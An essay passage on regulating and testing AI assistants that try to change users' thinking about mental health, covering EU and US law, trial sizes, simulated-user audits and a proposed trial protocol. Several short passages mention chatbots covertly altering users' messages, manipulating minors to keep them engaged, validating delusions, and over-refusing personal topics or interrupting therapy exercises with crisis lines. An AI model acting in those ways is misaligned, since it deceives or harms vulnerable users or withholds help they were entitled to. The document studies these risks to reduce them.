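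Regulators don't have to prove that a company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because an effect is enough. But the threshold of significant harm leaves a lot of manipulation outside the ban. An assistant that secretly softened the angry message would deceive the user without doing much damage, so Article 5 would probably allow it. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the Act covers outcome harm but not process harm alone.

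According to the Act's introductory text, harm can accumulate over time, so the Act might cover a companion chatbot that gradually isolates a user from their family. It would be difficult to prove that the chatbot caused the isolation, though, because the user and their family may already have been drifting apart.

The Act's introductory text says the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. The European Commission's guidelines discuss a chatbot that helps people stop smoking but causes some discomfort and stress. The Commission doesn't consider this significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary, the health benefits outweigh it, and the chatbot has no hidden aim. That seems right for smoking, because the benefits of quitting are well established. A company that wants to make its users less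 suspicious of their colleagues would have much less evidence that the discomfort was worthwhile.

Article 50 adds a duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious. A company can meet that duty without disclosing that the system is trying to change them.

### American state laws

The United States has no equivalent of Article 5, but several states regulate AI therapy or companion chatbots. Their laws differ mainly in what makes a product subject to them.

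Illinois has one of the strictest laws. Since August 2025, nobody may offer therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but they can't let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The law defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. But it exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and it isn't clear whether a conversation with ChatGPT about someone's anxiety counts as self-help material.

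Also in 2025, Nevada banned AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, and from offering systems specifically programmed to do so. Utah instead allowed mental health chatbots on conditions such as disclosing that they are AI and limiting the use of personal data for advertising. Its law covers a chatbot if the supplier says, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. A supplier can gain a legal defence by following a written policy that includes testing whether the chatbot poses a greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This test is sensible, but few companies have the deterioration rates needed to carry it out.

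California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, applies whether or not a product makes health claims. It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, with exceptions for products such as customer-service bots. A general-purpose assistant with a memory could well meet this definition, even if its maker advertises it for office work. Operators must publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

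Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and to remind users of every age at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. A Washington law passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027 addresses influence more directly by requiring operators to prevent manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a companion chatbot, such as expressing distress when the child tries to leave.

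### The FDA and intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The agency can look at other evidence of intent, but it relies heavily on what the company says in its labels and advertising. An app marketed as a treatment for major depression is a medical device, while one marketed for managing everyday stress may count as a low-risk wellness product, which the FDA generally does not regulate.

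The FDA has allowed some software with fixed content onto the market as treatment, including Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression that it cleared in 2024. Generative chatbots are harder to assess in advance. In November 2025 the agency asked an advisory committee, whose advice isn't binding, to consider a hypothetical generative chatbot for adults with major depression, available at first only on prescription and later more freely. At that time, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

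Woebot's maker spent years running trials and sought the FDA's approval, then closed the app in June 2025. The founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. People who lost access to Woebot could still discuss their depression with ChatGPT, which had not gone through the FDA's approval process because OpenAI doesn't sell it as a treatment.

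### Regulating by claim or by function

A law can regulate a product by claim, meaning what its maker says it does, or by function, meaning what it actually does or how people use it. Utah's reasonable-person test falls between the two.

An inspector can easily check what an advertisement claims, and a company knows before launch which rules it has to follow. People in distress are especially likely to trust a product that promises treatment, so it is reasonable to demand evidence for that promise. Because the rules apply only to products that promise treatment, an assistant can still comfort someone after a bad day without its maker needing a medical licence.

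Functions are much harder to define. A sensible friend might ask the same questions as a CBT thought test. Suppose a law required special safeguards in every therapeutic conversation, 2% of conversations qualified, and a classifier correctly identified 95% of both therapeutic and non-therapeutic conversations. Among 1,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 19 of the 20 therapeutic ones and wrongly flag 49 others, so 72% of the flagged conversations would not be therapeutic. Developers worried about fines might make their assistants refuse all personal topics, which would hurt people who can't get any other help.

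American legislators must also consider freedom of speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, and treated talk therapy as protected speech. Courts have not settled how much protection a chatbot's replies have, but a law that restricts what an assistant may say about someone's feelings would probably face a similar challenge.

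The main argument for regulating by function is that a product can harm users however it is advertised. ChatMind and ordinary ChatGPT had similar effects on depression in the trial that compared them, but only ChatMind is presented as a mental-health product. A company can also avoid rules based on claims by replacing "treats anxiety" with "helps you feel calmer" without changing the software. Worse, these rules put the heaviest burden on companies that say openly what they are trying to do and test whether it works. A company that never mentions mental health has little reason to find out how many of its users get worse.

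It makes sense to use both approaches for different duties. A company that claims its product treats depression should have to show this in a trial. Duties to look for harm should depend on what a product does, and they could apply to the whole product once it has many personal conversations, so that nobody has to classify each one correctly. OpenAI would then not have to prove that ChatGPT cures anything, but it would have to measure whether people who regularly discuss their problems with ChatGPT are getting worse.

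## How to design and test an assistant that tries to change its users

A company testing whether its assistant harms users would find many possible harms in the research literature but few estimates of how often they occur. For *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) screened 3,137 articles and kept 119. The 32 theoretical papers among them mention 22 types of harm, including emotional dependence, reinforced delusions and the sudden loss of support when a chatbot's servers shut down. Diel and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how often these harms happen or how badly they affect people.

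The studies that collected data fill little of this gap. Of the 29 studies on using chatbots for mental-health support, 18 examined replies to test prompts and only two examined patients' conversations with a chatbot. Another 36 papers concern emotional dependence, but more than half of them measured people only once, so they can't separate cause from effect. One study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression.

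A 2025 review in *World Psychiatry* by Hua, Siddals and Ma classified 160 chatbot studies from 2020 to 2024. Of the studies of language-model chatbots, 16% had tested clinical efficacy, meaning whether symptoms improved, and 77% were still at an early stage of validation. The 16% figure is often repeated as the share of chatbot interventions that have had rigorous efficacy testing. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this version.

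The 16% is a share of studies rather than products. Several of the studies may be about the same chatbot, and many products may not have been studied at all. The studies in that 16% were also not necessarily rigorous, because a study can measure symptoms without a control group. The review ended before the Therabot and Kai trials appeared, but small, uncontrolled studies are still common. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* covers 27 studies from 2023 to 2025, of which 18 had no control group and 15 had fewer than 50 participants.

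### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of people get clearly worse over three months without a new feature and 6% do with it. To detect that difference, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the deterioration rates without and with the feature. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the feature has no effect. The 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting the rise if it is real, at 80%. With these rates, n is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.01², or about 8,150 people per group.

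If 5% of people would otherwise get worse, a trial the size of Therabot's, with about 105 people per group, has 80% power only to detect a rise to about 17% or more. It could easily miss a doubling to 10%. But among 100 million users, a rise of one percentage point would mean a million more people getting worse.

A trial needs more people if deterioration is already common. About 12% of people on waiting lists in depression trials get worse, and detecting a rise to 13% takes more than 17,000 people per group. The trial needs far more people if most participants never encounter the feature. If only a fifth do, a 1-point rise among them becomes 0.2 points across the whole group, and the trial needs about 190,000 people per group. A company can avoid this by randomising people when the feature would start, rather than randomising everyone with an account.

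Even a large trial can miss a rare but serious harm. If none of 8,150 people has a psychotic episode, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700 (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people). At that rate, about 37,000 of 100 million users would have an episode.

### Tests with invented users

Developers can run cheaper tests before any real user is at risk. In the simplest, they send a model a single message and score its reply. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* describes a study in which widely used models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts and did worst on delusions. Developers can repeat such a test after every update, but results may vary between tests. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that 11 studies used eight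 different standards to judge replies.

A reply that looks safe by itself can also be wrong in context. Suhas and colleagues gave four models 250 moments from simulated sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for PTSD in which clients deliberately relive a memory to learn that they can bear it. In one, a client relives a car crash, and the recommended reply asks how distressed they are. Two models told the client that they were safe and should breathe slowly, which interrupts the treatment, and one added a crisis line.

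A general safety test might reward those replies, and perhaps it should, because an assistant often can't tell a therapy exercise from an emergency. The study's most striking result, a sharp drop in quality at the highest level of risk, also comes from only six scenarios, and the three models acting as judges agreed poorly on whether replies were therapeutically appropriate. The scores for CBT exercises were more consistent. One model's completion rate on those exercises fell from 92% to 71% when the researchers made the client's thoughts more severe, and a feature that challenges frightening thoughts could fail in the same way.

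*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), by researchers at King's College London and elsewhere, argues that testers should judge the whole course of a conversation rather than its last message. Someone can lose sleep, withdraw from friends and become more certain of a false belief even though no single reply looks dangerous. The researchers want testers to report when a chatbot first validates a delusion, how long the problem lasts and whether a safety message has any lasting effect. They also want short tests checked against longer, realistic conversations.

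In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots in conversations of up to ten exchanges. They created 30 simulated users by combining each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission to take a risk. A language model played each user three times with each chatbot, making 810 conversations. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

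Concern scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users prone to mania or psychosis. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. In some conversations, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the chatbot continue. Scores were about 0.4 points lower over the next five exchanges, so an early correction reduces concern but doesn't eliminate it.

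These results don't measure how often real users get such replies. The simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, and each conversation ended when they succeeded or after ten exchanges. Part of the rise in concern may therefore come from the simulated users pushing harder each time. The researchers also tested the chatbots through developer interfaces, which lack some of the safeguards and memory of the consumer products.

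Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, simulated up to four weekly sessions with clients who had alcohol problems. After each chatbot message, the client model updated ten scores for states such as hopelessness and craving before it replied. Between sessions it generated a diary of the week, which could include a relapse, a suicide attempt or a decision to quit therapy. The researchers compared four ordinary chatbot set-ups with a self-help booklet and a chatbot they told to shame clients. Every client of the shaming chatbot quit after one session, so the simulation can detect at least very bad therapy.

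It is less clear whether the test can detect slightly harmful therapy. Simulated clients dropped out, so only 369 of a possible 720 sessions took place. The chatbots may have driven them away, or simulated clients may give up more readily than real ones.

### Checking simulations against people

Researchers have mostly checked whether simulated users seem realistic, not whether they react as real people would. Nine people with clinical training or experience rated the realism of Steenstra's simulated clients at 3.77 out of 5 on average, though one complained of dialogue like "a dramatic Disney movie". When the simulated clients filled in clinical questionnaires, their hopelessness scores correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with the levels given in their descriptions. This shows that the model could follow the descriptions, but not that a remark that made a simulated client more hopeless would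 do the same to a real one.

In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, 27 clinicians rated a sample of exchanges. Their ratings correlated 0.49 with the automated judge's and 0.41 with one another's. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but that level of agreement means clinicians are not a very firm standard. Suhas and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of real and synthetic therapy sessions, which were equally readable but differed in when and how often therapists checked clients' distress.

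*PSYCHE* (2025) tests chatbots that interview psychiatric patients. Each simulated patient has a specified disorder and history, so a tester can check whether the chatbot discovered them. Testers have no comparable way to check whether a conversation will leave someone worse off in three months. To develop one, researchers could collect transcripts and later questionnaire scores from consenting users, simulate people with the same starting points, and see whether the simulation predicts who got worse. Until someone does this, researchers shouldn't compare simulated deterioration rates with real ones. For example, Suhas and colleagues cite a simulation in which 34.4% of interactions with character chatbots led to deterioration, but models answered the questionnaires in place of people.

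### Tests with real users

Experts can review transcripts for problems that automated tests miss. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* provides a 34-item checklist that includes a chatbot's therapeutic approach and whether it keeps appropriate boundaries. Reviewers can spot a misleading question or a missed mention of suicide, but transcripts don't show later effects, such as how the user slept that night. The King's College London researchers point out that people in very different states can use similar words. They recommend asking users after a conversation how certain they are of a belief, how open they are to contrary evidence and how strongly they want to keep talking.

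A company can measure a feature's effect on users by randomly assigning eligible users either to get the feature or to join a holdout group without it, then measuring both groups in the same way. This catches harms nobody predicted if they affect something the company measures. It can miss harms to users' families. It can also miss harms that develop slowly if the company soon gives the feature to everyone.

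The average may also hide what happens to a few heavy users. Torous (2026), in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities*, cites data from more than 6,000 young Americans whose median use of AI apps was under a minute a day, while a small group spent more than 40 minutes. A company should analyze heavy users separately, but identify them by their use before the trial, since the feature may change how much people use the assistant.

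Adverse-event reporting is meant to catch rare and unexpected harms. Users, relatives and doctors can describe what happened in their own words, and clinicians can investigate. Reports alone can't show how common a harm is, because many people never report and publicity prompts others to. In a trial, researchers can ask both groups the same questions at fixed times, though Torous notes that digital mental-health trials still have no agreed framework for this. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of 21 studies, found that few monitored adverse events systematically.

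Counting alarming conversations doesn't measure harm. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress, but many of them would be distressed without ChatGPT. The King's College London researchers propose linking donated transcripts to health records, which could show whether the conversations came before the illness. Because transcripts contain private information about partners and colleagues who haven't consented, researchers would need to remove identifying details and restrict access.

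### Design choices and their costs

Most evidence for the safeguards below is indirect, because researchers have rarely tested them one at a time.

An assistant could wait until users ask before trying to change how they think. The two preventive programmes that left people worse off had both approached people who hadn't asked for help, though that may not be why they did harm. The main drawback of waiting is that people who would benefit but never ask get no help. If a chatbot prevented deterioration as well as therapy for depression seems to, about 70 of every 1,000 people who missed out would deteriorate unnecessarily. No chatbot has been shown to do this, but the possible loss is large enough to justify a one-sentence offer that users can ignore.

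Telling users the assistant's aim lets them refuse and makes a hidden agenda harder to maintain. The disclosure probably won't make them much better at resisting bad advice, just as AI labels didn't protect people from flattery. Some users will find the explanation tedious or decline help that would have worked, and a warning could make a few expect to feel worse. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a statement that takes ten seconds to read.

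Small steps limit the damage from a mistake. Testing one prediction about Friday's dinner is easier to undo than adopting a new explanation for why all of one's friendships failed. But a user can't delete a changed belief the way an assistant can delete its notes, and many small changes can add up. Small steps may also be too weak to help, which is one suspected reason the shortened DBT courses failed.

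An assistant that asks about symptoms every two weeks can notice when a user is getting worse, much as outcome feedback helps therapists. But this creates a detailed record of someone's mental health, which hackers could steal or a company could use for advertising. The company could keep the scores on the user's device and collect them centrally only from people who agree. Users who feel worst may stop answering, so the assistant should check in with people who stop and not assume they are doing well.

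A stopping rule pauses the attempt to change someone when their scores worsen. At each check, about 2.5% of people whose symptoms haven't changed will cross a typical threshold for reliable deterioration, so as many as 14% could trigger a false alarm over six checks. Repeating the questions a week later would remove many of these false alarms. The rule may also interrupt someone whose anxiety has risen temporarily because they are facing a fear, so the assistant should pause the exercises but remain available to talk.

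Assistants seem better at recognising distress than at acting on it. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research in which chatbots spotted distress well but often failed to refer users to help. Suhas and colleagues found that models can also refer too readily, inserting crisis lines into therapy exercises. Having staff step in costs money and means a stranger may read private messages. Torous warns that a "human in the loop" may offer only symbolic reassurance unless a company specifies who is responsible, what they can see, when they act and what they can change. Referral also achieves little if the nearest therapist has a six-month waiting list.

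Finally, developers need to retest after updates. Tessa became unsafe after a software change, and Torous notes that safety may depend on the model, its instructions or the product around it. A company that updates its model every month can't run a three-month trial with 16,000 people each time. It could run the single-reply and simulated tests on every update, keep a permanent holdout group to measure longer-term effects, and save full trials for major changes. Freezing the model would keep the evidence applicable for longer, but users would miss improvements, including safer replies.

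### A protocol for challenging catastrophic thoughts

Catastrophic thinking means treating the worst outcome as likely. The person dreading dinner might type, "I'll say something stupid on Friday, they'll all laugh, and I'll have to resign." The proposed feature takes the user through the CBT thought test for each of these predictions and asks how they would cope if the worst happened. If the evidence supports the fear, for example because the user has had a written warning at work, the assistant stops challenging it and helps them prepare.

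Developers would first test the assistant on single replies and with simulated clients, including some whose fears are justified. Clinicians would then read the conversations of 200 consenting volunteers. If a problem affects at least one user in 67, there is about a 95% chance that it will appear in at least one of the 200. The developers would fix any serious problem and repeat this stage before starting the main trial described below.

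| Part of the trial | Specification |
|---|---|
| Eligible | Adults who describe a feared outcome and accept a one-sentence offer of help |
| Not eligible | People with current suicidal thoughts, signs of psychosis or mania, or a present threat such as a violent partner; the assistant offers them other help |
| Disclosed beforehand | The aim, both versions of the help, random assignment, other sources of help, unknown rate of harm, use of data, and the right to stop |
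| Feature group | The assistant questions the feared prediction and helps the user test it |
| Control group | The same assistant gives practical help with the situation but doesn't try to change the prediction |
| Main outcome | Deterioration after three months: a rise of at least 4 points on the GAD-7 or 6 on the PHQ-9 |
| Other outcomes | Average symptoms, accuracy of predictions, sleep, relationships, reliance on the assistant and adverse events |
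| Harm threshold | No general release unless the 95% confidence interval for excess deterioration lies entirely below 1 percentage point |
| Size | About 20,700 people per group |
| Follow-up | Every two weeks for three months, then at six and 12 months, including people who stop using the feature |

The disclosure could be short: "I can help you test this worry. We'd look at evidence on both sides, and the worry may turn out to be justified. Some people might feel worse, and we don't know how many. You can say 'stop' at any time." A separate page would explain the trial and the data, and the assistant would check that the user understood the main points before asking for consent.

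The control group gets practical help because ignoring someone's worry for three months would be unethical and unrealistic. Describing both versions as reasonable ways to help should also make people less disappointed if they get the ordinary one. As in the UK advice trial, harm from using the assistant at all would go undetected unless a third group agreed to manage without one.

Both groups answer the same questionnaires, and the same rule applies to every user. If someone's score rises past the threshold, the assistant repeats the questions a week later. If the rise persists, it pauses any thought-challenging exercises, asks what has happened and offers a referral to a named service or a call from a clinician. The researchers still count that person in their original group. If the company later dropped these checks, the trial would no longer show that the feature was safe.

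The feature could improve symptom scores by falsely reassuring users, so the trial also tests whether their predictions become more accurate. After each exercise, users estimate how likely the feared event is, and later they report whether it happened. About one in five of the events they rated 20% likely should occur. If half of them do, the feature is talking users out of justified fears, even if their anxiety has fallen.

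The harm threshold requires positive evidence of safety, so finding no significant difference between the groups is not enough. The sample size calculation assumes that 8% of people in each group deteriorate, roughly the upper end of the range in the UK advice trial. For 90% power, the earlier formula uses 1.28 instead of 0.84, which gives 15,500 people per group. If a quarter of them miss the three-month follow-up, each group needs about 20,700 people at the start. The total of 41,400 would be enormous for a university trial, but it is only about one in 29,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

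A limit of 1 percentage point is a value judgment. Among a million users it still allows almost 10,000 extra cases, so the company should also have to show a worthwhile benefit. The company should publish the limit before the trial starts and let an independent board decide whether the results meet it. The board would review serious events as they occur and could stop the trial early. Each of its statistical checks would need a stricter threshold than a single final analysis would, because checking the data five times at the usual 5% threshold would produce a false alarm about 14% of the time.

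Missing answers could still overturn the result. If a quarter of each group doesn't respond, and deterioration among these people is 4 points higher in the feature group, they add 1 point to the overall difference. The researchers should pay people to complete the follow-up whether or not they still use the assistant, and phone a random sample of those who don't respond.

If the feature passes, the company could release it under the same eligibility rules while keeping 5% of consenting eligible users in a holdout group for another year. Those users might miss a useful feature, so the board should end the holdout early if the benefit becomes clear. People with suicidal thoughts or psychosis would need a separate, smaller study with clinicians on call, because 20,000 healthier users completing the exercise safely would be weak evidence that it is safe for them.
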